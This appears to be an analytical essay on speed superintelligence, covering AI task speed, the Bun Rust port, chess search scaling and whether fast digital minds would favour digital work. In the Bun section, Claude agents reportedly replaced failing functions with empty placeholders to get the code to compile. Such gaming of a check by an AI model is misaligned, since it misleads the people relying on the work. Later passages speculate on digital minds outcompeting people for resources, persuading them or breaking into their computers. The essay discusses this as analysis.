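Some customers will pay more to wait less. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times faster and costs twice as much per token. Hanson expected an hour of an emulation's subjective time to cost about the same across a wide range of speeds, but for language models the price per token already rises at speedups well below tenfold.

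### From tokens to finished work

The speedup factor s compares amounts of human-equivalent thinking, so tokens per second do not measure it. If a model writes 30 times faster than a person talks but needs ten times as many words to solve a problem as a person solving it aloud, it is only three times faster on that problem. Talking and typing speeds are also poor measures of how fast people think, because people often pause to think and sometimes see an answer without putting the steps into words. A model's advantage can also be much larger than the difference in output speed, for example when it recalls in one sentence a fact that a person would have to look up.

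A model that produces tokens faster can still take longer to finish a task if it writes more of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 get the same score on its index of ten tests, but Astra writes about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Fable produces more tokens per second, but at the speeds in the table it takes almost twenty minutes to write its tokens, while Astra takes just under nine.

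Many tasks also involve waiting. A model working as an agent writes a command, waits for another program to run it, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a test based on professional work, Artificial Analysis counted 24 of these turns per task for Astra, 45 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. If each turn includes a ten-second wait, Fable waits ten minutes per task and Astra four. Fewer turns are not always better, though, and Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on this test.

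The time a task takes is therefore roughly

task time = reading time + (tokens written × time per token) + waiting time

and a faster chip shortens only some of these terms. OpenAI estimated task times in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded on 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7%. Fewer steps and tokens could account for much of that gain even if Astra wrote no faster.

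We would estimate s for a task by dividing the time a skilled person needs by the time the model needs to do it equally well. The result would differ from task to task, and s is undefined for tasks the model cannot do.

This ratio is different from the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for new models. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or in two days, because eight hours is how long the task takes a person. Running the same model on chips twice as fast would halve its writing time but leave its horizon at eight hours, as long as the test sets no tight deadline. A more capable model could have a longer horizon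 and still be slower.

The number of copies is another factor, separate from speed. When a task splits into many independent pieces, extra copies can reduce the time it takes as much as extra speed can, and it may be hard to tell from the outside which one caused the reduction.

### How much of the Bun port was speed?

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large programming project done with AI. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so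 his guess about the engineers deserves more caution than his counts of tokens and tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. In a typical workflow, one Claude translated a file or fixed an error, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with at most four running at once. Each used 16 Claudes, so at the peak about 64 were working together, producing 1,300 lines a minute.

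None of that code worked at first. According to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors, some 16,000 by Sumner's count, took about 12 hours. The automated tests on six combinations of operating system and processor began on 8 May and did not all pass until 14 May. More than half of the 11 days therefore went on running tests and fixing the problems they revealed.

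The Claudes wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, an average of 726 tokens a second. Sumner doesn't give the speed of each Claude. If each wrote at 66 tokens a second, the speed of the later Fable 5.1, an average of 11 were writing at any moment. One Claude writing nonstop at that speed would have needed about 2,900 hours, or four months, to produce the same text. Three engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 6,000 hours. On these assumptions, one Claude did the work only about twice as fast as one engineer.

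Three years of one engineer's work in 11 days is a speedup of about 100, which we can now split into factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Working nights, weekends and holidays | 4.4 |
| Several Claudes writing at once | 11 |
| Each Claude working faster than an engineer | 2.1 |
| All three multiplied | about 100 |

The split is a rough estimate. If the streams ran at 100 tokens a second, the last two factors would be about 7 and 3. If the engineers could have finished in six months, a Claude would have been no faster than an engineer. The calculation also leaves out time spent waiting, which would have made a single Claude even slower. But with any plausible figures, more of the gain comes from parallel work than from the speed of each stream.

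That may seem odd for a model that writes 20 times faster than people speak, but most of its writing didn't end up in the program. The port added about a million lines, and the Claudes wrote almost 700 tokens for each, though a line of code contains perhaps ten. The rest presumably went on reasoning, reviews, commands and failed attempts. The Claudes also had to read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, which would take a person over 30 years without a break. An engineer who already knows the code doesn't need to reread it for each repair.

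The Claudes also spent much of their time not writing. If 64 of them had written nonstop for 11 days at 66 tokens a second, they would have produced 4 billion tokens, almost six times the actual number. Sumner describes several causes of delay. He had forgotten to raise the server's disk speed, so one slow file search could freeze everything for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The Claudes needed supervision too. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders until he changed the instructions.

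Parallel work created problems that one faster Claude would not have had. Within two minutes of the start of the full translation, several Claudes were running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had to forbid those commands and divide the Claudes among four separate copies of the code. But Bun was unusually easy to divide, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, file by file, and a test suite with about a million checks could catch most mistakes. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. A project in which each design decision depended on the previous one would have gained much less from 64 Claudes.

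The port does not show that Claude has a three-year time horizon either, because the job consisted of thousands of small, checkable pieces. The result does seem repeatable, since Anthropic reports that its developers used similar methods to port ten other packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines in one month.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, includes the Bun port among the jobs that almost anyone might one day be able to run for a few dollars. It describes the advantages of digital intelligence as growing with computing power, and uses the number of AI copies as an example. If effective computing power, which includes better algorithms as well as more and better chips, keeps growing tenfold a year, in a decade the world could run ten billion AI instances for each one it can run today.

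They estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if spending on chips stopped growing. Porting Bun would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, so if prices followed costs, the same work would cost about $650 after four years. $165,000 would then cover porting about 250 programs of Bun's size at once. Each port would still take about 11 days unless the models, compilers and tests had also become faster.

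## Is a faster mind a more capable one?

A faster mind finishes its work sooner, but speed alone may not let it do anything it couldn't do before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the example of a dog's mind running at high speed through "a thousand years of doggy living", which would take about nine hours at s = 1,000,000. Most people would expect the dog to gain a lot of experience but still have a dog's mind.

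Vinge added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. On that view, people surpass dogs because of how their brains are organised, which a speedup doesn't change. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also thinks humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, even if nobody can pinpoint why. Raw computing power doesn't explain the difference either. Bostrom remarks in *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, that elephants and whales probably have more of it than people do.

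In *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to a mailing list, Bostrom had proposed a way to get genius out of dogs anyway. Someone trains twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on a tape. The dogs get their input from coloured lights and answer by pushing with a paw. Software copies of the dogs then do the same job at enormous speed. Each step uses the majority's answer, because the dogs won't all get bored and make mistakes at the same moment. A Turing machine can run any program if it has enough tape and time, so the poodles could simulate the brain of a human genius.

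The poodles would be very slow at simulating the genius. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the poodles completed one of these per subjective second, which is generous, then at s = 1,000,000 they would need 32 years of clock time to simulate one second of the genius's thinking. They wouldn't understand any of it, and someone much cleverer would have to supply the program. In a note to the 2014 chapter, Bostrom accepts that an average person with unlimited paper and time could also carry out any computation, but he thinks what matters is what a mind can achieve with finite memory in a reasonable time.

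### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building a better mind. A quality superintelligence could solve some problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of a speed or collective superintelligence. But Bostrom considers their indirect reaches equal, because each form could in time produce the others. For example, a speed superintelligence that lacked some insight could build a mind that had it.

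This doesn't help the dog, which cannot design a mind at any speed, and it helps a sped-up human only if humans are good enough to start the process. Bostrom makes this assumption when he puts present human intelligence in the same class as the three superintelligences, "under the supposition that we are able eventually to create some form of superintelligence". If the design of a better mind is beyond human understanding, extra speed won't help people find it. If people working at normal speed would need 200 years to build one, the same people at s = 1,000 would need about ten weeks, plus any time spent waiting for the physical world.

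The "we" in Bostrom's supposition also refers to a whole civilisation, whereas a single emulated lawyer would first have to learn computer science and might have no talent for it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to the whole book, arguing that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The post argues that a machine could reason abstractly and pass IQ tests but still be useless at building better AIs.

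That example largely doesn't apply to a speed superintelligence if it can do everything that human AI researchers can do. The post's other objection is harder to answer. If intelligence consists of many separate skills, there may be no single quantity to increase, and a designer would have to improve each skill in the right proportion. A commenter replied that an AI could make progress on several skills at once. That reply seems sufficient if the question is only what an AI could eventually do, but it leaves open how long the work would take.

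A human-like mind might not stay productive for long enough, either. Bostrom doubts that an emulation could safely live for thousands of subjective years, even with varied work and regular holidays, because it might go mad or fall into a rut. Its memory would also be finite, so eventually it would have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. Its operators could restart it from an earlier copy and hand over its notes, but the copy would have to relearn whatever the notes left out. Bostrom suggests designers of an artificial intelligence could reduce these problems.

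### When speed changes what a mind does

Hutter asks what happens when an agent, its environment or both run faster. If both speed up equally, they interact exactly as before, and the speedup has no net effect without an outside clock.

If the environment speeds up but the agent does not, the agent receives more information for each action it takes. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly answer immediately. The agent's decisions become better informed but less thought out, and beyond some point it cannot process all the extra information.

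A speed superintelligence is the opposite case, in which only the agent speeds up. Information arrives at the same rate in clock time but more slowly in the agent's subjective time, so the agent can think longer about each piece and its decisions should improve. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he considers this much less clear.

He then asks whether, if two programs give the same output for every input, the faster one is more intelligent. A faster computer can make a chess program either quicker or more skilled, depending on how the program decides when to stop searching. Suppose that two computers run the same program, and one is ten times faster. If the program always examines exactly 1,000 positions before it moves, both computers play the same moves, but the faster one plays them sooner. If the program instead thinks for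 five seconds per move, the faster computer examines ten times as many positions and usually plays better.

A faster mind is therefore more capable when a task has a deadline and the mind can use the extra thinking. Many AI programs can, because they keep improving their answer for as long as they run. Hutter adds that on realistic learning problems such programs tend to level off before they reach the best answer. On some tasks no further improvement is possible, so a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot get better by running faster.

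### What chess programs gain from thinking longer

Chess allows a clean measurement because researchers can change only how long a program thinks. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions. A search then tries possible continuations, using the network to evaluate each new position, and can reveal that an attractive move has a strong reply.

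Braun tested the finished network with five search budgets against Stockfish 13, a strong chess program, which he limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, from 50 openings played once with each colour. He tested each budget against two versions of Stockfish, and the table uses the rating from the closer match. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

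| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The first hundred searches added more to the rating than the next 900, and the gain per doubling kept falling. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, so the last two steps may not differ, but the drop after 1,000 searches is too large to be noise. Part of the drop may have occurred because Braun ran searches in parallel, without using each other's results, 4 at a time at the 10,000 budget and 16 at a time at the largest. A faster processor could have run them one after another.

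Even so, the total gain is large. Increasing the number of searches a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, raised the rating by 795 points, enough for an expected score of 99% against the version limited to 100. A mind with s = 1,000 has about ten doublings of speed over a human, and if each one helps a little, together they can be enough to win almost every game.

The gains are smaller in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000-game matches between two versions of a program called Obscuro, one with twice as much time per move as the other. With an eighth of a second per move, Obscuro scored about 56% against the version with a sixteenth. The advantage held for the next two doublings and then shrank, until the version with four seconds scored only 52.3%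 against the one with two. The six doublings add up to about 200 Elo points, or an expected score of roughly 77% for 64 times as much thinking time. Hidden information might explain some of the difference from ordinary chess, since no amount of thinking reveals where an unseen piece stands, but Obscuro and the ordinary chess program also differ in many other ways.

The history of computer chess shows much less flattening. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022) examines chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power they used grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated 200 points when planning its hardware. But the later programs also benefited from six decades of better ideas about how to play.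 Plausibly, extra speed helps any one program less and less, while better programs make new uses of it possible. For a mind that never changed its way of thinking, the gains from speed would look more like those of Braun's network than those in the history of chess.

Language models can use extra time to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make several attempts at a problem. How much repeated attempts help depends on whether something can check them. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, the chance of solving the problem is 63% with 100 attempts and nearly 100% with 1,000. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success because it lacks the necessary idea.

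Without a checker, the model might choose the answer it reached most often. Suppose it gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. More attempts would then make it more likely to choose the wrong one. If some problems are like this, its accuracy across all of them would level off below 100%. A longer chain of reasoning can avoid this because later steps can correct an early mistake, but they can also build on it.

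### A thousand times faster, or a thousand minds

The same amount of thinking can come from one mind at speed s or from s minds at human speed. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace favours the fast mind, partly because a group's members lose time communicating. She grants groups only one advantage, their diversity of knowledge and approach, and thinks a single fast mind could make up for it by varying its approach over time.

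This reply works quite well for knowledge. If a profession takes ten years to learn, a mind at s = 1,000 could learn a thousand of them in ten years of clock time, as long as a thousand students would need to learn one each. The fast mind could then combine all that knowledge itself, if its memory could hold it, while the thousand graduates would have to explain their fields to one another. However, a group of trained people could start immediately.

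Varying one's approach is harder than it sounds. Suppose that only one approach in a hundred solves a problem. If a thousand people choose independently, at least one of them will almost certainly pick an approach that works. A fast mind that keeps returning to the same twenty approaches has only an 18% chance of success, even if it tries each one fifty times. People are often poor at noticing their own habits of thought, and an emulation would inherit this weakness.

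A large group also contains unusual talent. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them. An average person running a million times faster does far more thinking but has no such talent, and may never do what one Einstein could. Bostrom similarly doubts that an office building full of hacks could write a novel equal to Proust's. Anyone choosing whom to speed up would presumably choose Einstein, who could then work on problems that can't be divided among 700,000 people.

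Grace's argument is strongest when the choice is between one fast mind and many copies of it, as will often be the case with software. The copies start with the same knowledge, talents and blind spots, so they lose most of the advantage she conceded to groups.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live in deeper water. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by putting far more people and money into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014.

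Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them. He grants that machines would be better at keeping up with a large body of knowledge. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how much of the decline comes from harder problems. One blamed the organisation of science, which he thought cannot absorb most of what its researchers discover. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If the first commenter is right, one fast mind would avoid some of the losses, because it wouldn't depend on thousands of colleagues reading its papers.

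Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, and cites the chess ratings among his examples. The chess result depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 242 points above its opponent scores about four times as many game points as the opponent does. Measured by that ratio, performance improved about 70,000-fold as computing power increased a hundred-million-fold. Thorstad is right that performance grew far less than computing power, but by this measure it still grew exponentially.

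His target is a long, accelerating rise in machine intelligence, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A speed superintelligence might go a good deal further, because it could afford to spend much more thought on each new idea. To see how much further, suppose that some purely intellectual field gets harder as quickly as chip research did. Each further year's worth of progress, at the ordinary pace, then takes about 7% more work than the one before. If the researchers run at a constant speed s for t years of clock time, their progress in ordinary years is

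progress = ln(1 + k × s × t) / k

where k = ln(18)/43, or about 0.067.

| Speedup factor (s) | Progress after one clock year | Progress after ten clock years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year's worth | 8 years' worth |
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 165 | 200 |

At s = 1,000, the researchers make 63 years of progress in the first year. Without diminishing returns they would make 1,000, but 63 is still enough to put them far ahead of everyone else. Running another thousand times faster would less than triple their first-year progress. By the tenth year, researchers at s = 1,000 would add only about a year and a half of progress per year, because the remaining problems would be so hard. To keep up their initial pace, they would have to keep getting faster or find better ways to think.

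## Would a fast mind prefer digital objects?

Bostrom infers that a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects, because the physical world would be so slow for it. He suggests that it could live in virtual reality and make its living in the information economy. The inference has to rest on what such a mind would lose by waiting. The preference seems obvious if we picture a person stuck at high speed among people who barely move, but that person would be bored, and a machine might not be.

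### How long the waits would be

The table converts four ordinary delays into subjective time.

| Event | Clock time | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching data from a computer's main memory | 100 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Network round trip to the far side of the world | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Hearing a spoken sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 35 days |
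| Producing a batch of chips | 3 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |

A person treats the first three as nearly immediate and has to plan only around the chips. For a mind at s = 1,000,000, only the memory access is still quick.

Digital objects also seem slow to a fast mind, because they run at the speed of computers. In his 2011 essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell points out that ordinary computers will always seem slow to minds that run on the same kind of hardware. At s = 1,000,000, a processor core with a 1 GHz clock completes only 1,000 cycles per subjective second. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do 5,000 additions a second in 1945. A large modern machine has millions of cores, but the extra cores don't speed up serial work. Some of the tests in the Bun port took more than a minute each, and a minute is about 17 subjective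 hours at s = 1,000 and almost two subjective years at s = 1,000,000.

Data would also arrive slowly. At s = 1,000,000, a gigabyte-per-second link would deliver a kilobyte per subjective second, about as much as an old telephone modem. Cannell concludes that such a mind couldn't browse the web in the usual way and would have to keep its own copy of most of the internet. A very fast mind would therefore prefer digital objects that are nearby and need little computation. It might wait longer for the result of a big simulation on the other side of the world than for a physical switch to flip in the same room.

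### Light at the speed of a jet plane

Bostrom observes that light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane. At s = 1,000,000, a signal therefore takes about as much subjective time to cross the world as a flight takes for a human passenger. Light would travel the 20,000 kilometres to the farthest point on Earth in 67 milliseconds, or 19 subjective hours. A human passenger on an airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour would need 22 hours.

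A digital mind could travel as data, so the signal delay would be the same whether it phoned someone on another continent or went there. But the call would use much less bandwidth, because a mind contains far more data than a message. Cannell estimates that a mind contains 100 terabytes and that all transatlantic cables together could carry about 8 terabits per second in 2011. Even using all of that capacity, the mind would take 100 seconds to cross, or more than three subjective years at s = 1,000,000.

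Better technology cannot shorten these delays much. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. At that speed, the 40,000-kilometre round trip to the far side of the world takes 0.19 seconds, nearly all of the 0.2 seconds in the table.

Fast minds that need to talk often would have to move closer together. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, assumes that a conversation works if a signal's round trip takes at most two subjective seconds. At ordinary human speed, light can cover 300,000 kilometres each way in that time. At s = 1,000 the limit shrinks to 300 kilometres, so colleagues could still live in different cities. At s = 1,000,000 it is 300 metres. Bostrom similarly suggests that the members of a very fast team might live in computers in the same building.

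Henson then designs a town for such minds, a hollow sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling. Its surface has room for a single layer of about 28 million computers, each the size of a coffee cup. Each tenfold increase in speed shrinks the sphere's diameter by a factor of ten and its surface by a factor of a hundred, so a town at s = 10,000,000 would hold only 280,000 minds.

Electricity might limit the population more than light does. Henson assumes that each mind uses 20 kilowatts, so the whole population would use about a sixth of the electricity the world generates. But this requires hardware a thousand times more efficient than a brain. If the hardware were only as efficient as a brain, each mind would need 20 megawatts, and all the world's electricity would support fewer than 200,000 of them.

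Beyond the Earth, the delays get long quickly. At s = 1,000,000, a reply from the Moon takes a month, and one from the far side of the Earth's orbit takes 63 years. (Henson gives over 2,000 years for this, but the arithmetic is wrong.)

Some trading programs already cluster in this way. Henson quotes a news report that trading firms took over buildings in Lower Manhattan to get a few microseconds closer to the point where the internet's cables enter the city. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond lead can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The programs need to be close because they compete for the same trades. A fast mind that worked alone, or whose work didn't depend on quick replies, would have no such reason to move.

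Cannell expects groups of fast minds in different places to drift apart into separate cultures, because each would produce new ideas faster than it could share them. He compares a society at s = 1,000,000 with the Roman Empire and with America before the telegraph. The comparison seems too pessimistic if we consider only the delay. A reply from the far side of the world would take 2.3 subjective days, whereas the Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter one way across part of the United States. At s = 1,000,000,000, the reply would take more than six subjective years, twice as long as Magellan's expedition took to sail around the world.

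### Sensing and acting at high speed

A nearby object can still be hard to see or move quickly. Sandberg explains that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because a sensor that receives energy at a rate I and takes f samples per second collects only I/f of energy in each sample.

Suppose each pixel of a camera in a dark room receives a million photons per second. At 50 frames per second, it collects 20,000 photons per frame. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by about √N, which here is 141, or 0.7%. A mind at s = 1,000 that wants 50 frames per *subjective* second needs 50,000 frames per second. Each pixel then collects 20 photons per frame, and the noise rises to 22%. At s = 1,000,000, each pixel gets one photon every 50 frames, and the picture is almost entirely black.

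The mind could add frames together until the picture became clear, but it would then get clear pictures no more often in clock time than a person does. To get them more often, it would need a larger lens or stronger light. Sandberg concludes that fast systems work best in intense environments.

Moving something takes time as well. A command to a robot arm at distance L takes L/v seconds to arrive, where v is the speed of the signal, and news of the result takes just as long to come back. A processor that completes f cycles per second therefore waits

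2L/v × f = 2Lf/v cycles

For an arm one metre away, with signals at 200 million metres per second and a 1 GHz processor, this is only ten cycles.

But the formula leaves out the time the arm takes to respond. If the arm needs a tenth of a second to move, the processor waits another 100 million cycles. The signal delay would be that long only if the arm were 10,000 kilometres away. For anything in the same building, nearly all the delay comes from the size and weight of the moving part. Sandberg adds a term for this delay that grows with the size of the device. Bostrom suggests very small limbs for the same reason.

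At s = 1,000,000, a tenth of a second is 28 subjective hours, but a slow arm can be easier to control well. Sandberg compares a controller that reacts too late to someone steering a boat who keeps turning too far one way and then the other. A controller that reacts quickly enough can keep the boat straight. He also mentions airbags, whose electronics have 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to determine whether to fire. A mind at s = 1,000 would have 15 to 30 subjective seconds. Fast minds might therefore be unusually good at operating physical machines, even if the machines seemed very slow to them.

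### What waiting costs

The argument for preferring digital objects is about opportunity cost, the value of whatever one gives up by choosing something else. A mind at s = 1,000 that sits idle for an hour while a machine builds a prototype gives up half a working year, whereas a human engineer gives up an hour. Sandberg makes the same point about faster computing in general, because the more one can do in a given interval, the more one loses by wasting it.

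The mind loses this time only if it does nothing else while it waits. In the teacup passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom's fast mind reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap before the cup lands. A reader of Henson's article similarly objected that Magellan's backers wouldn't have done nothing for the three years until his ship came back, and that a mind running a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects.

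Suppose a robot needs one person's full attention while it works. A mind at s = 1,000 would spend a thousandth of its time supervising the robot. For each hour the robot works, the person and the fast mind would both spend one subjective hour supervising it.

A fast mind with ten robots would spend 1% of its time on them. Unless it can get more robots, it will spend nearly all of the other 99% on thinking, reading, programming and other digital work. At s = 1,000,000, it would need a million robots to keep it busy. We can therefore expect a fast mind to spend most of its time on digital objects even if it doesn't prefer them, because it would run out of physical work to supervise. This conclusion is safer than Bostrom's, and it holds despite the objection about doing several things at once.

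When everything a digital mind wants to do next depends on one result, it can't fill the wait with other work, but it could run more slowly or stop until the result arrives. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggested that a traveller to Alpha Centauri could slow its own clock until the trip seemed as short as it liked. On ordinary digital hardware, a paused mind takes up only memory and frees its processors for other minds. Pausing is least attractive in a race, because the mind falls behind any rivals that keep running.

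Whether a mind objects to waiting depends on its goals. Several commenters accused Cannell of assuming that machines would be as impatient as people. Their example was a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. It would wait for any length of time if that led to more paperclips. One commenter pointed out that even this AI has a deadline, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Another answered that this doesn't make subjective time important: "One day is one day, whether or not it feels like a century." The deadline is in clock time, so it is the same for slow and fast minds.

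A mind's discount rate is the rate at which it values a reward less the longer it has to wait. Suppose the rate is 5% a year. If a mind at s = 1,000 counts subjective years, a reward one clock year away is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ of its full value, which is practically nothing. If it counts clock years, the same reward is worth 95% of its full value. An emulation of a person might count subjective years, since it would inherit human impatience, while someone designing an AI could choose either.

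Even a patient mind may have reasons to avoid slow projects if the world changes quickly. Sandberg argues that faster computing can make long projects such as infrastructure less attractive, because the funding, technology and requirements may all change before anyone finishes them.

Cannell replied to the commenters that his argument was about economics, not patience. A starship is very expensive, might never arrive, and would take hundreds of years to double a civilisation's population. Spending the same resources on better computers would double a population of AIs within a few years.

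This argument is stronger, but it doesn't depend on subjective time. Both rates of return are measured in clock time, so an investor who thinks at human speed should make the same choice. Speed matters only indirectly, for example if fast minds improve computers more quickly and so raise the return. Cannell's conclusion also depends on computers continuing to improve, and he accepts that space travel would make sense if that growth ended completely. One commenter thought that with minds running a million times faster, the growth would soon end in clock time, and whoever had set out for the stars first would then have the most resources.

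### Digital means and digital ends

A mind prefers digital means if it uses software wherever software will get it what it wants. It prefers digital ends if what it wants is itself digital, such as a proof or a pleasant life in a virtual world. The argument from opportunity cost supports only a preference for digital means. For example, a fast mind that wants a bridge has good reason to design and test it in software, but its speed gives it no reason to settle for a simulated bridge.

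In some fields, digital work is enough to finish the job. Among the recent achievements of AI systems, Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A program or a proof can stay inside a computer from the first idea to the final check. Other achievements on the list still need physical work. AI systems have suggested new uses for existing drugs and improved the circuits of production chips, but somebody still has to test the drugs on patients and make the chips.

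In finance, trades are digital and the money can buy physical things. But much of the advantage of speed comes from being ahead of other traders, so a mind a thousand times faster than its rivals may earn little more than one twice as fast. Thinking faster also doesn't make news arrive sooner. Sandberg reports that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 1973. Traders who stopped to check what the tweet meant would have been too late.

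Persuasion starts with a digital message, but people read and decide at their own pace. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of a conversation, which gives fast systems a reason to talk mostly to each other. Bostrom also expects them to do this. A fast mind that needs something from people could talk to many of them at once. At s = 1,000, listening to one sentence would take about 50 subjective minutes, but the mind could hold about a thousand conversations in parallel and give each as much attention as a human speaker would. The people it persuaded could then do physical work for it, although at human speed.

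Whatever a digital mind wants, it needs chips, electricity and repairs. If a part fails and a technician takes four hours to replace it, the mind waits 167 subjective days at s = 1,000 and 456 subjective years at s = 1,000,000. The mind could prepare by keeping spare copies of itself on other machines, but those need electricity and maintenance too. Cannell imagines a nanotechnology that could replace a whole generation of computers in eight hours. A mind at s = 1,000,000,000 would still wait almost a million subjective years for the new ones.

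Even a mind with purely digital goals has to take an interest in the physical world. A mind that only wants to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and it needs factories, power stations and land to get those.

### Growing inward or outward

Hutter distinguishes two ways a society of digital minds could grow. In an inward explosion, the society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until it reaches the best computer physics allows. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency.

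During an inward explosion, people outside could only watch. For a while they could record the digital society's activity and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind. Later, their equipment would be too slow to record it, and they could measure only crude properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that they would still recognise what they saw as intelligence. The society would have good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise.

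An outward explosion would put people in competition with the computers for resources. Hutter expects people to lose because the digital minds would be more intelligent. People could flee for a time, but the computers might eventually spread too quickly for anyone to escape.

His distinction is based only on matter, which makes a society that turns inward look safer than it might be. Even if it never bought another chip, it could still trade on stock markets, persuade people or break into their computers, so people outside would be spectators only if it also left them alone.

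Hutter wrote in 2012 that computing was growing both inward and outward, and it still is. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power available per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 3 and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5. If we count the first two together as inward growth and spending as outward growth, the yearly factors are about 4.5 and 2.5. Dollars are only a rough substitute for matter, but there is no sign in these figures that people stop building data centres when chips and algorithms improve.

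Even if fast minds preferred digital work, we couldn't tell from that which direction their society would take. Hutter thinks that growth usually follows the path of least resistance, and that people already explore virtual worlds partly because exploring the deep sea and space is so expensive. But he also expects digital minds to compete for computing power. Those that wanted more would tend to get it and multiply, until most minds in the society were like them.

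Two other commenters reached similar conclusions. One of Cannell's commenters thought that outward-looking civilisations would always outcompete inward-looking ones for resources. One of Henson's accepted that a single community of fast minds might have to stay small, but pointed out that it could found new communities, which could found others, until they filled the universe with "squabbling fiefdoms". Both arguments need only a few minds with outward-looking goals, which could end up with nearly all the matter even if most fast minds were happy to stay where they were.

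### The Temporal Singularity

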